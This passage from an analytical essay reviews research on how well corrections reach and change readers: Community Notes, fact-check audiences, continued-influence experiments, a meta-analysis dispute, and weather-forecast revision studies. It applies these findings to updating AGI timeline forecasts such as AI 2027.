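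The reduction over a post's whole life is much smaller, at 15.3% in Chuai and colleagues' estimate and 16.3% in Renault and colleagues'. Half of a post's reposts come within about six hours. The average note appears 15 hours after the post in Renault and colleagues' data, by which time the post has had almost 80% of its reach. Halving the remaining fifth of its reach would cut the total by 10%. The actual reduction is larger because popular posts get their notes sooner.

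Chuai and colleagues estimated that if every note had appeared two hours after its post, total reposts would have fallen by 53.1%. A more persuasive note would achieve far less. If 62% fewer later reposts means 15.3% fewer overall, then stopping all later reposts would mean, very roughly,

15.3 / 0.62 ≈ 25%

fewer overall. Notes that came late also worked less well on the reposts that remained. The reduction was 68% for notes that appeared four to eight hours after the post, but 46% for those that took 20 to 24 hours.

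These studies mostly measure how well a note protects people who haven't yet seen the post. The original audience saw it in the first few hours, and a note that appears the next day doesn't reach them unless they come back. Even then the post may be gone, because a visible note makes authors more likely to delete it. Deletion stops the claim from spreading further but also removes the correction. Among posts whose notes scored close to the threshold for display, authors deleted 15.8% of those just above it and 8.6% of those just below.

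### Notices to people who engaged with a post

X can reach part of a post's original audience. In February 2023 the company, then called Twitter, began notifying users when a Community Note appeared on a post they had liked, replied to or reposted, according to Digital Rights Monitor's *Twitter rolls out alerts for Community Notes* (2023). It later extended the alerts to even the most popular posts, according to Social Media Today.

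X sends these notices only after a note has been visible for 24 hours (Engadget, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*, 2026), presumably because raters can still change their minds and remove it. With a median delay of about 18 hours before the note appears, the notice goes out about 42 hours after the post. Someone who reposted it in the first six hours hears about the note at least a day and a half later.

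On July 8, 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, announced that the company would send a chat message to anyone who had interacted with a post that a Community Note later corrected. Engadget suggested that users might find a message harder to ignore than a notification. Hutchinson (2026), in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates*, thought the plan largely duplicated the existing notices. An account called @NoteUpdates had begun sending the messages by August 1, according to a short Arabic report from Akhbaar24, *"إكس" تنبّه عند التفاعل مع المنشورات المزيفة*.

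Facebook, Instagram and Threads have a similar system. Meta's *Community Notes* explains that the company notifies "some people" who reposted a post, commented on it or asked for a note, but it doesn't seem to notify people who only liked the post.

Neither company appears to have published how many recipients open these notices, or whether those who open them stop repeating the claim. X could find out fairly easily by withholding the notices from a random sample of users and comparing how many in each group later delete their repost. It has the necessary records, and Twitter ran the same kind of test on the notes themselves.

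Notices sent to people who liked, shared or answered a post are a promising design, but their effect is unknown until somebody tests it. They would miss most of the original audience, since most people who see a post don't do any of these things. If one viewer in fifty does (an invented figure), the notices would reach only 2% of that audience, even if every recipient read and believed them. That 2% may matter more than its size suggests, because it includes the people who passed the claim on.

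### Who sees fact-checks

Fact-checking organisations publish corrections on their own sites and accounts, where people have to seek them out. A 2017 study that Chuai and colleagues cite found that more than half of American adults had never visited a fact-checking website.

For *Partisan news users in the United States and India*, Ray, Bhalla and Taneja collected the accounts of more than 7 million people who, in March 2021, followed selected partisan news outlets or fact-checkers on Twitter in the two countries. They found that the people who followed fact-checkers were mostly the heaviest news users, on either side, who also followed a great many other accounts. This contradicts a common explanation for fact-checkers' small audiences, which is that partisans, especially on the right, avoid them.

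This fits a pattern that media researchers call double jeopardy. A small outlet has fewer users than a popular one, and those users are less loyal because they tend to consume a bit of everything. A casual reader will see the most popular sources and little else. Following an account is only a rough measure of whether someone sees its posts, and some users will have seen fact-checks that others shared. But the people who share posts are also more active than average.

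In *Inattention and Differential Exposure*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues studied why belief in widespread election fraud had lasted when so many articles disputed it. They used records of the web pages that a representative sample of Americans visited around the 2020 and 2022 elections. About half of the sample opened no article about election fraud. Most of the rest, even among Donald Trump's supporters, saw more articles questioning the claims than accepting them. Visits to fact-checks were particularly rare, but when the researchers gave people one to read, it reduced false beliefs, including among Trump's supporters.

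The records don't cover television, conversation or the text of social media posts, where many people presumably came across the claims. A claim that fits in a headline or a speech can reach people who never open an article, but its correction usually can't.

The 2027 date spread in much the same way, through the scenario's title, while the later dates stayed in technical blog posts. If those posts drew the same kind of audience as fact-checks do, most of their readers already followed AI closely and were the least likely to have taken 2027 as a firm prediction.

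### Long reports and podcasts

A correction's speed matters only relative to how fast the original spreads. Half of a post's reposts come within six hours, and the median note appears after 18 hours, or about three half-lives. Nobody has published the half-life of *AI 2027*, but even if it was as long as a month, the note about the modal year came nearly eight half-lives after publication, at 233 days.

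The comparison is unfair to forecasters in one respect, because it assumes a correction is available from the start. Fact-checkers can dispute a false post within minutes, but nobody can publish an update before the forecast has changed. Error fixes and clarifications could be published quickly, and the Community Notes figures are a good argument for doing so. For updates, the figures suggest only that most of the original audience will be gone by the time there is a change to report.

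Long documents may keep attracting readers for years. If they do, a late correction on the page would do more good than a late note on a post. The early visitor figures for *AI 2027* can't show whether this is happening.

Community Notes would be a poor tool for revising an old forecast. Volunteers write notes on posts they think are misleading, and a forecast that was reasonable when made doesn't fit that description. An old post also gets little attention, so few raters would see a note on it. Notes are better suited to clarifying what a forecast said. If a post claims that Kokotajlo predicted the end of humanity in 2027, a volunteer can quote what he actually wrote.

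The studies above all depend on records that podcasters don't have. X logs who liked a post, and PubMed and Scopus show who cited a paper. A podcast host sees download counts spread over several apps and can't tell which listeners heard the passage with the date in it. Listeners also repeat what they heard to other people, and a correction note can't be attached to those conversations.

Newsletters are the easiest place to run a proper trial. An author who changes a forecast could email the new date to a random half of the subscribers who received the old one, ask both halves three months later what date the author currently gives, and only then tell everyone else. If 30% of the uninformed half would name the new date anyway, and the author wants a good chance of detecting a rise to 40%, the number of answers needed from each half is about

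(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 353.

At RetractoBot's response rate of 6%, the trial would need a list of about 12,000 subscribers, which several AI newsletters have. Respondents would be keener readers than the rest, so the result would probably overstate how many subscribers the correction reached. Deliberately leaving half of the readers with an outdated date for three months is also a drawback, though a smaller one than leaving all of them with it, as usually happens now.

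## Experiments on beliefs after correction

People can understand and remember a correction and still reason from the old claim. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. They have studied versions of it since at least 1975, when Lee Ross and colleagues asked volunteers to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told some volunteers that they had done better than average and others that they had done worse, then revealed that the scores were made up. *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher’s Credibility?* (Greitemeyer and Sagioglou, 2015) reports that volunteers with good scores still believed they were better than average at the task, and those with bad scores still believed they were worse.

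### The warehouse fire

In the best-known version, published by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert in 1994, people read short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) reused the story in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* and describe it in detail. The story has 15 messages. The sixth implies that oil paint and gas cylinders, carelessly stored in a closet, helped cause the fire. The thirteenth says that this was wrong and the closet was empty. Some participants read a version without the correction, in which the thirteenth message is about injured firefighters leaving hospital.

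Participants then answer questions such as what could have caused the explosions. The questions don't mention paint or gas, so anyone who brings them up does so unprompted. Coders give a point for each answer that blames the paint or gas. "Gas cylinders exploded" scores 1, and "bales of paper catch fire easily" scores 0. Researchers use other questions to test whether participants remember the facts of the story and the correction.

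Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, a conference paper from the year before, gave average scores for 81 students:

| What the messages said | Inferences that fit paint and gas | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a denial | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then a denial and signs of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
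| Empty closet from the start, signs of arson | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The correction effect is how far belief falls after a correction, compared with no correction. For the bare denial it is 4.32 − 4.14 = 0.18. The persistence effect is how much more people rely on the claim after a correction than people who never met it, which is 4.14 − 2.10 = 2.04. The denial therefore removed only 0.18 of 2.22, or about 8% of the claim's effect, although 95% of the students who read it could recall it afterwards. (The comparison is a little unfair to the denial, because the students who never heard of paint and gas had also read about arson, which gave them something else to blame.)

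In another experiment in the same paper, Johnson and Seifert also asked 61 students directly what was responsible for the fire. Only 13% named the paint and gas, though 64.5% had referred to them somewhere as if they were really there. Those figures include students who never saw a correction, but they show that the results depend heavily on the question asked. A newsletter reader might correctly give an author's new date but still plan a career or a budget around the old one, and a survey that asked only for the date would count that reader as corrected.

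The 1993 result is among the more pessimistic. When Connor Desai and Reimers ran the story online with 78 Americans, the denial alone clearly reduced references to paint and gas. Adding arson as an alternative cause reduced them too, but the sample was too small to show whether it worked better than the denial alone. In most later experiments, a correction reduces reliance on the claim but not to the level of people who never heard it, which *Can you believe it?* (Ecker and Antonio, 2021) describes as the standard pattern.

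### Why people keep using the old claim

One explanation is that the correction leaves a gap in readers' account of the fire. The paint and gas explained the explosions and toxic smoke. If the closet was empty, nothing explains them, and a faulty account may be easier to reason with than an incomplete one. The arson version tests this by supplying another explanation, and it cut the inferences from 4.14 to 2.60. Those students still mentioned paint and gas almost as often as the others (3.25 times against 3.71), so they hadn't forgotten them, but they used them less to explain the fire.

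Another of the 1993 experiments tested whether merely reading about paint and gas would affect students' inferences, and found that the claim mattered when it explained something. Some students read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas. Most remembered this when asked, but they averaged only 1.13 inferences involving the two, compared with 3.40 among students who had read about the closet and then the denial.

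A second explanation is that the old claim comes to mind automatically, while remembering that it was withdrawn takes effort and sometimes fails. In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) had some of their 64 students read the denial straight after the claim and others read it several messages later. If the only problem were conclusions drawn before the correction, the students who read the denial sooner should have drawn fewer. The two groups drew equally many conclusions from the withdrawn claim, so some students must have gone back to it after reading that it was false.

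Prompt correction matters a great deal on social media because most of a post's readers see it within hours. In this experiment, correcting sooner made no difference to what people believed if they saw both messages. But the delay was only a few minutes, so the result doesn't show what happens when someone has believed a claim for eight months.

In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tested the two explanations against each other. Their 435 participants read about a waterworks that shut down after fish died. The story gave a cause, which a later source withdrew. The sources were either credible journalists or less credible bloggers. Some participants learned the source just before each statement, and others only afterwards, but well before the final questions. If the error arises while people build their account of events, the source should matter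 only when they learn it first. If it arises when they recall that account, learning the source late should matter too, since by then they know whom to trust.

The credibility of the sources changed people's judgements only when they learned it beforehand. Hey and colleagues measured participants' understanding of the story twice along the way. That understanding accounted for all of the effect of the first source's credibility and part of the effect of the second's. This is good evidence that much of the problem arises during reading, although they also report some effects that the gap explanation can't account for alone.

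People may keep relying on a corrected claim because they don't believe the correction. In a 2010 experiment by Guillory and Geraci, a substantial minority of participants suspected that the withdrawal was a cover-up, and those participants relied more on the original claim. O'Rear and Radvansky found evidence in 2020 that only people who disbelieve a correction may continue to be influenced by the original claim. If they are right, the effect needs little explanation in terms of memory, because someone who rejects a correction has good reason to keep using the claim.

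Ecker and Antonio tested this by varying who issued the correction and asking participants to rate, from 0 to 10, how far they believed the claim and its withdrawal. Those who believed the withdrawal relied less on the claim, and withdrawals from untrustworthy sources did nothing at all. But substantial continued influence remained even when participants rated the withdrawal as highly credible. Disbelief therefore explains some of the effect and probably not all of it. (I'd add a caveat on their behalf if the ratings ran to 10 out of 10, but they are averages, and a reader who puts 8 on a correction still has some reason to hedge.)

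*Vaccination against misinformation* found that when an expert or a trustworthy source issued the withdrawal, participants' belief in the claim predicted how much they relied on it, but their belief in the withdrawal did not. People can accept a correction without lowering their belief in the original claim by the same amount.

### A retracted paper about escalators

In 2014 Tobias Greitemeyer tried the design on a real retraction, in an experiment described in *The Undead Findings are Among Us* (Zwaan, 2014). Some psychology students read a summary of a study by Lawrence Sanna, in which people who had just ridden up an escalator behaved more generously than people who had ridden down. Other students read nothing. All of them rated how likely it was that height and generosity are related and wrote down their thoughts. Half of those who had read the summary then learned that the journal had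 retracted the paper because Sanna's data were fabricated, and everyone gave the ratings again.

Students who learned of the retraction believed in the link less than those who didn't, but more than those who had never heard of the study. Students who had come up with more reasons why height might make people generous held on to the belief more firmly. That fits the gap explanation, though people who found the idea plausible from the start would also find it easier to think of reasons for it.

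The evidence that some belief remained after the retraction is weak. The experiment had 155 students, and the difference between those who heard of the retraction and those who never heard of the study only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). A commenter on Zwaan's post pointed out that the two averages, +0.34 and −0.29, were on either side of zero and that perhaps neither differed reliably from it. Another commenter calculated a Bayes factor of about 1, which means the data fit "no difference" about as well as "some difference". Zwaan wanted the experiment repeated before anyone relied on it, which seems right.

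Some corrections work completely. Greitemeyer and Sagioglou told 114 people that Sanna's university had demanded the retraction of an article. Those who then learned that the accusation was false raised their average rating of Sanna from −0.16 to +1.85 on a scale from −5 to +5, while people who never heard the accusation gave +1.63. In *Did He or Didn’t He?*, participants formed an impression of a fictitious man from statements such as one about kicking a dog. When the researchers withdrew the statement, participants disregarded it entirely in two of three experiments.

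The difference may arise because an opinion of a person doesn't need a chain of causes, as an account of a fire does. Greitemeyer and Sagioglou also cite an experiment by Davies in which false beliefs survived correction only if participants had thought of an explanation for them or been given one. *Why we continue to believe false information* (Willmot, 2019) reports a similar finding by Anne Hamby and colleagues, who suggest that people keep a withdrawn claim when it helps them understand cause and effect. If so, the date in *AI 2027* should be hard to dislodge, because the scenario is one long explanation of how it comes about. A forecast that states only "50% by 2032" should be easier to correct, because it gives readers no such explanation.

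### How large the effect is

In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published a meta-analysis of experiments on corrections to false claims about science. Its abstract said that attempts to debunk such claims were, on average, not successful. The average effect was d = 0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.26. (The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals differ.)

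Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that the average pooled two different things. Simmons (2025) made the same objection in *Meaningless Means #4*, using a diet as an analogy. Someone who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five has succeeded by five pounds and fallen short by five, but nobody would average the two and conclude that the diet did nothing.

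The meta-analysis counted correction effects as positive numbers and persistence effects as negative ones. When Simmons separated them, the correction effects averaged d = 0.48 and the persistence effects d = −0.39. With equal numbers of each, the average would be

(0.48 − 0.39) / 2 = 0.045.

(Simmons's footnote gives 0.055, which is a slip.) The published figure is higher because the collection has more correction effects. According to Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to* Butler and colleagues, 45% of the experiments measured only correction, 27% measured only persistence, and 28% measured both. Every 100 experiments therefore supply about 73 correction effects and 55 persistence effects, and

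(73 × 0.48 − 55 × 0.39) / 128 ≈ 0.11.

The headline number therefore depends on which of the two effects researchers measured. It would have been −0.39 if they had all measured only persistence and 0.48 if they had all measured only correction, even though the same people would have changed their minds by the same amounts.

A little algebra shows what the pooled number means. Let U be the average belief of people who saw the claim and no correction, C the belief of people who saw both, and N the belief of people who saw neither. The pooled effect is

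[(U − C) − (C − N)] / 2 = (U + N) / 2 − C.

The effect is zero when C is halfway between U and N, so a pooled effect near zero means that corrections remove about half of what the claim added. Few people would guess this from the words "not successful". Simmons's two averages give a similar answer, since 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.39) is about 55%. The 55% is very rough, because the two averages come from partly different experiments, and Simmons warns readers not to quote either one as a general result.

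Chan and Albarracin replied that they had meant to measure whether corrections eliminate a false belief, and that combining different measures is what a meta-analysis does. They also pointed to publication bias. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the experiments on correction, and small studies that found little persistence seemed to be missing from those on persistence. Pooling the two sets made the collection look balanced.

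I think the objectors are right about the headline, in that most readers of an abstract will take "not successful" to mean "no effect". Chan and Albarracín have the stronger argument on publication bias, which probably makes the correction effect look larger than it is. But two opposite biases can make the overall picture look balanced while the average is still wrong.

They calculated a correction effect of d = 0.39. Simmons's persistence effect is also 0.39 but measures something different. Their correction effect is lower than Simmons's correction effect of 0.48 because their statistical model treats several results from one study as independent. Both correction effects are much smaller than the 1.14 to 1.33 that Chan and colleagues found for corrections in general in a 2017 meta-analysis.

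The two sides also disagree about how other researchers understood the paper. Butler and colleagues examined 52 papers that cite it and judged that 18 (35%) cited it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracín counted only six of the same 52. They excluded, for example, a 2023 paper stating that debunking is "not only ineffective on average" but often harmful, because that paper referred to the pooled "debunking effect" and not to the correction effect. This is a weak reason to exclude it, since a reader of that sentence will conclude that corrections don't work.

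The headline figure has itself been through an error fix. The 2023 version gave d = 0.19, and it became 0.11 after the authors found mistakes in how they had coded the effects. At least six of the 52 papers quote 0.19, including one from 2025 of which Albarracín is an author. But Simmons reported in June 2025 that the journal was still processing the correction, and the six papers date from 2023 to 2025, so most or all of them probably quoted the figure that was then in print. They don't show that anybody ignored the correction. A fair test would count only papers submitted after the corrected version appeared, and nobody seems to have done that yet. (One of the six gives the p-value as 0.31 instead of 0.131, so a number can also go wrong without any correction.)

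### Withdrawn evidence and new evidence

People can disagree about what a sensible reader should believe at the end of a story about fires or fish. In *Retractions*, Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis used coloured balls instead, so that there was a right answer.

A computer picks a "truth ball", which is equally likely to be yellow or blue, and puts it in a box with four "noise balls", two yellow and two blue. Participants see the colour of each ball drawn from the box, but not whether it is the truth ball or noise. Each ball goes back in before the next draw. After every draw, participants give the probability that the truth ball is yellow. Later in the round, they either see another draw or learn whether an earlier ball was noise, and learning that it was noise is the retraction.

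Suppose the draws are yellow and then blue. If the truth ball is yellow, three of the five balls are yellow, so a yellow draw has a 60% chance. If the truth ball is blue, it has a 40% chance. The two draws cancel out, and the right answer is 50%. Now compare two ways the round can continue:

- A new yellow ball comes out. The right answer becomes (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 60%.
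- The computer reveals that the blue ball was noise. Only the first yellow draw still counts, and the right answer is again 60%.

A new yellow ball and the withdrawal of a blue one are equally strong evidence, but participants responded less to the withdrawal. Either should move the log-odds of a belief by ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405. A new draw moved them by 1.081 times that amount, and a retraction by 0.478 times. For someone starting at 50%, a new yellow ball therefore raises the belief to about 61%, and the withdrawal of a blue one raises it to about 55%. Across all rounds, a new draw moved beliefs by 7.4 percentage points on average, and a retraction by about half as much. After a retraction, beliefs were still 3.2 points from where they would have been without the withdrawn ball.

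Participants could see the earlier draws on the screen, so memory wasn't the problem. They had no reason to distrust the computer or to care which colour won. Gonçalves and colleagues think retractions are difficult because they are indirect. A participant told that a ball was noise has to work out which colour it was and what it had been evidence for before learning anything about the truth ball. Participants took about 6% longer over retractions and made larger errors. They did better when the computer retracted the latest draw, perhaps because they could return to their previous answer.

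The experiment also shows when continued influence would be reasonable. The computer chose which ball to check at random, and some of the balls it checked turned out to be the truth ball. But editors and critics usually check what looks suspicious and announce only the failures. If a critic reviews a forecast and objects to one part, readers have some reason to trust the other parts slightly more than before, so it may be right for their belief to fall by less than the full amount.

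For forecasters, the finding matters mostly when they fix errors. When Lifland and Jurkovic added a note about a bug in their timelines model, they also said that it had shifted the median by about nine months. Without that figure, readers would have had to work out the effect on the forecast date themselves, and most would probably have adjusted their beliefs too little.

### What helps, and for how long

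Offering a replacement explanation is the oldest remedy and has the most support, starting with the version of the fire experiment that gave arson as the cause, but it rarely removes the original claim's whole effect. Chan and Albarracín's meta-analysis found that detailed corrections did better than simple denials, and many of the papers that cite it do so for that finding. But the comparison pooled experiments that measured correction with experiments that measured persistence, so a type of correction could look better merely because researchers had tested it in the first kind.

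Evidence now suggests that corrections work better when they repeat the false claim. Communicators used to be advised against this in case repetition made the claim more familiar and therefore more believable. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, participants relied less on a withdrawn claim when the correction explicitly reminded them of it, and they were better at recalling the old cause, the new cause and the withdrawal. Wellons and Wahlheim found in 2025 that showing people the old false headline, labelled as false, before the true one improved their memory for the correction and the accuracy of their beliefs. Reminders probably help because readers notice the conflict when they see both versions, and otherwise may store the new claim without connecting it to the old one.

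A forecaster can repeat the old forecast in a correction with one sentence that gives the old median, the new median and the reason for the change. The Effective Altruism Forum post that announced Cotra's revision had both dates in its title. The newspaper stories about *AI 2027* also put old and new dates side by side, but those dates were of different kinds. Repeating the old number helps readers replace it with the new one, whether or not the two are comparable.

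Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, gave participants a detailed warning about the continued influence effect at the outset. Participants then relied less on the withdrawn claim, but still relied on it to some extent. Saying in the original forecast that the date will probably change is a simple version of this warning. Greitemeyer and Sagioglou cite work in which some of the effect remained even after several retractions.

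The experiments provide much weaker evidence on how long the effects of corrections last. In most of them, participants answer the questions within an hour, often after ten minutes of an unrelated task. The few longer studies had mixed results. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. John Carey and colleagues tested fact-checks about COVID-19 in the United States, Britain and Canada, and the effects didn't last, even when people saw the fact-checks repeatedly. Both studies involved false claims that people keep encountering in daily life, which gives them many chances to return to the old belief. People also keep encountering an old forecast when it is in a famous title, so they have the same chances to return to believing it.

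If a forecaster publishes new dates every quarter, each correction needs to last only about three months, but most of these experiments were shorter than that.

### From false claims to forecasts

Every participant in these experiments sees the correction, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to what a blog post will achieve. But an updated forecast replaces the old one, and people in the warehouse experiment did best when they were given a replacement.

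The average also doesn't show how individual readers respond. If corrections remove half of a claim's effect on average, every reader may have moved halfway, or half may have changed their minds completely and the rest not at all. This matters for the formula's belief step. In the second case, about half of those who notice the correction would go on to use the new date. In the first case, hardly any would, because they would all have settled somewhere between the old date and the new one.

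Most importantly, the standard of success used in the laboratory suits retractions but not updates, because an update can leave much of the old belief in place. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, reads a forecast that puts it at 50%, and adopts that figure. A year later the forecaster lowers it to 35%, and the reader does the same. The correction effect is 50 − 35 = 15 points, and the persistence effect is 35 − 10 = 25 points. The pooled score is (15 − 25) / 2 = −5, so a perfect response to the update would count as a failed correction.

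A better measure is how much of the distance from 50% to 35% the reader covers. Someone who stopped at 42% would have covered a little over half of it, and someone who went back to 10% would have gone much too far. Overshooting hardly comes up in experiments on false claims, but it is a risk for forecasts, because a reader who hears that the date has moved may dismiss all the forecaster's numbers as worthless.

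## Revised forecasts, trust and expected trends

Forecasters risk looking unreliable if they change a number and being wrong if they don't. Weather services face this choice every winter, because their models' predictions improve as a storm approaches. In October 2016, forecasters warned western Washington State of destructive winds on the coming Saturday. By late Friday an extreme event looked less likely, but they didn't immediately downgrade the public forecast. Saturday was windy but not extreme, and critics accused them of gross exaggeration.

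### Two forecasts of the same snowfall

In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) measured how revising a forecast or leaving it unchanged affects trust. Psychology students saw one snow forecast from Monday and another from Tuesday, then advised schools on whether to close on Wednesday. They lost 2 points for closing a school, or 6 for keeping it open if six inches or more fell, and could exchange leftover points for cash. Tuesday's forecast repeated Monday's in half of the main trials. It was exactly right in half of them and missed by two inches in the others. After learning how much snow fell, students rated their trust in that week's forecasts on a six-step scale.

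| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 363 | 162 | 158 |
| Trust lost when the forecast changed | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Trust lost when the final forecast was wrong | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Trust when the forecast changed and was right | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Trust when it stayed the same and was wrong | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |

Inaccuracy reduced trust more than inconsistency did in every experiment. But in the first two, only half of the forecast changes crossed the six-inch threshold for deciding whether to close, while every error did. When all the changes crossed it in the third experiment, they reduced trust nearly as much as errors did. Revisions probably reduce trust more when they alter what people should do, as moving a forecast from 2027 to 2030 would for someone choosing a degree.

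Burgeno and Joslyn conclude that forecasters should update, partly because students trusted a changed forecast that proved right more than an unchanged one that proved wrong. That difference wasn't statistically significant in the third experiment. It also leaves out the revisions that turn out wrong and the old forecasts that turn out right. Suppose a forecaster who uses new information will be right 80% of the time, and one who ignores it will be right 20% of the time. With the third experiment's ratings, revising earns an average trust of

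0.8 × 3.21 + 0.2 × 2.89 ≈ 3.15

and holding still earns

0.2 × 3.70 + 0.8 × 3.11 ≈ 3.23.

In the first experiment, trust ratings were 3.18 for revising a forecast and 3.06 for leaving it unchanged. These are about the same, although the reviser is right four times as often. The better reason to revise is that it gives people the right number.

The students also learned the outcome within a minute or so, whereas someone who forecasts AGI loses trust over a change immediately and over an error only years later. The ratings students gave before learning the outcome are therefore the closer match to AGI forecasting, and changing a forecast lowered those ratings by 0.14, 0.19 and 0.32 points. These losses are small and seem to have been limited to the individual forecast. Students saw six forecasts in a row from each fictional weather company, and their trust in the companies that kept changing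 their forecasts almost never declined over the six. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who publishes a new date every quarter.

The students moved roughly nine-tenths of the way from the old forecast to the new one. In the first experiment, an extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised a student's own estimate by 0.83 inches, and an extra inch in Monday's raised it by 0.11. Tuesday's forecast therefore had 0.83 / 0.94, or about 88%, of the combined weight, and the other two experiments give 96% and 86%. People adjust far less in the warehouse fire case, where they often keep believing much of the original claim after a correction. A snow forecast has no story for readers to hold on to, and everybody knows from experience that it will change. *AI 2027* does have a story, and not everybody knows from experience that a forecast like it will change.

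### Adding a probability

In a later experiment, Burgeno and Joslyn (2023, *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*) gave 398 students 130 pairs of forecasts based on records of a real snowstorm. Half of the students saw only the predicted inches of snow. The others also saw the chance of six inches or more, for example 4 inches of snow with a 30% chance of at least 6.

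Students who saw the probability trusted the forecasts slightly more (3.99 against 3.82 out of 6) and lost less trust when a forecast missed. They also made better decisions. Closing loses 2 points and wrongly staying open loses 6, so a school should close whenever the chance of heavy snow exceeds 2 / 6, or 33%. A school can't tell from a forecast of 4 inches whether the chance is above 33%. Similarly, a reader can't tell from a median of 2030 whether the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 is 10% or 36%, and the reader's decision may depend on that difference.

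The researchers were surprised to find that trust rose slightly when the forecast changed, and they doubt that this applies generally. Most of the changes in this storm were upward, and in 72% of those cases snowfall exceeded even the second forecast, so students repeatedly saw forecasts become more accurate. Fewer than a third of the changes crossed the six-inch threshold.

Probabilities may also help only when they are reliable. Half of the students in the first 2020 experiment also saw probabilities, but heavy snow fell half the time whatever the stated chance, and the probabilities made no difference to trust. For the 2023 study, the researchers adjusted the probabilities to roughly match how often heavy snow fell. AI forecasters can't adjust their probabilities this way for AGI, which will arrive once or not at all, but they can for smaller predictions such as benchmark scores.

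### Expecting the next change

Readers may also expect a revised forecast to keep moving in the same direction. Hohle and Teigen (2019), in *When probabilities change*, call this the trend effect. If an expert cuts a probability from 40% to 30%, people expect the next figure to be lower still.

In earlier work by the same two researchers, 62 students in Oslo read about a fictional climate scientist who had predicted the sea-level rise by 2100 twice, in 2000 and 2013. Some read that her prediction had risen from 20 to 40 cm, and others that it had fallen from 60 to 40 cm. On average, the first group expected her to predict 50.1 cm ten years later, and the second group expected 36.9 cm. The scientist also gave the chance of about 3°C of warming. After a rise from 60% to 70%, the students expected her next figure to be 75.4%, and after a fall from 80% to 70%, they expected 62.2%. Only 16% of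 the students thought her latest figures were the best guess at her next ones.

Expecting a revised forecast to keep moving in the same direction would make sense if experts changed their minds too slowly. To test whether participants were allowing for this, the researchers told some of 243 Americans that the forecasts came from a computer model. About 68% of them still expected the trend to continue, compared with 73% of those who read about a human scientist. Human forecasters may in fact update too slowly, though. Cotra suspected that she did, and readers who agreed would have been right to expect further movement.

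A change in a forecast can alter how close an event feels, even when nobody asks what the next figure will be. In *How Changing Predictions Affect Our Decision-Making*, Collins describes an experiment by Sam Maglio and Evan Polman. They told 76 people that scientists put the chance of barn swallows going extinct by 2050 at 30%. People who heard that the figure had risen from 20% felt extinction was 36% closer than those who heard it had fallen from 40%.

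Readers who see that an AI forecast has moved from 2027 to 2030 could expect a further delay. In the Oslo experiment, students expected the next change to be between about a sixth and four-fifths of the size of the last one. If readers treated AI dates in the same way, they would expect a three-year delay to be followed by another of half a year to two and a third years, and they would plan for some time between mid-2030 and 2032. Readers who already thought AI was overhyped might expect a longer delay, because students with stronger beliefs about climate change tended to expect larger increases in the climate forecasts. However, the AI Futures Project's dates moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026.

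These readers' expectations are partly reasonable. The average of all the values a probability might take next should equal today's value, because a forecaster who expects to say 25% next month should say it now. A median date doesn't follow this rule. The invented forecast from the first section gives a 20% chance of AGI in 2027 and a median at the end of March 2030. Suppose 2027 passes without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else. The new median is the date by which half of the remaining 80%, or 40 points, has accumulated. The forecast puts 36 points in 2028 to 2030, and the other four accumulate by two-thirds of the way through 2031. The median has moved about 17 months later, although the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about anything. Readers should therefore expect a median to drift later for as long as the event doesn't happen. That drift comes from time passing, and a past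 revision is no reason to expect more of it.

Burgeno and Joslyn looked for the trend effect in their first and third experiments and found little. When Tuesday's forecast was higher than Monday's, only 10% of students' estimates in the first experiment and 4% in the third were higher still. When it was lower, 12% and 8% were lower still. One explanation is that Burgeno and Joslyn asked students how much snow would fall, whereas the Oslo students had to guess what an expert would say next. The snow forecasts also stopped on Tuesday, and students saw the result each time. AI forecasts are more like the climate forecasts, because they keep being updated and there is no outcome to check them against.

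Hohle and Teigen found that people expected a revised forecast to keep moving in the same direction, even when they had thought about the reasons for the revision or the two forecasts came from different experts. The effect disappeared when people also saw an earlier forecast that interrupted the trend, such as 70%, then 60%, then 70%. This suggests that publishing the whole series would be a simple remedy. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved earlier for years before it moved later again, and a reader who sees all of those dates has no single trend to extend.

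They also found that people penalize forecasters for revising in the wrong direction. If an event happened, people judged a forecaster who had gone from 50% to 40% as less accurate than one who had only ever said 40%. This is unfair to the reviser. The Brier score, a standard measure of error in which lower is better, squares the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens. The steady forecaster scores (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. The reviser scores 0.25 at first and 0.36 later, which averages about 0.31 if each forecast stood for the same length of time. People seem to blame the reviser for moving away from a better forecast. If AGI does arrive in 2027, forecasters who once said 2027 and then moved to 2030 can expect to be judged the same way.

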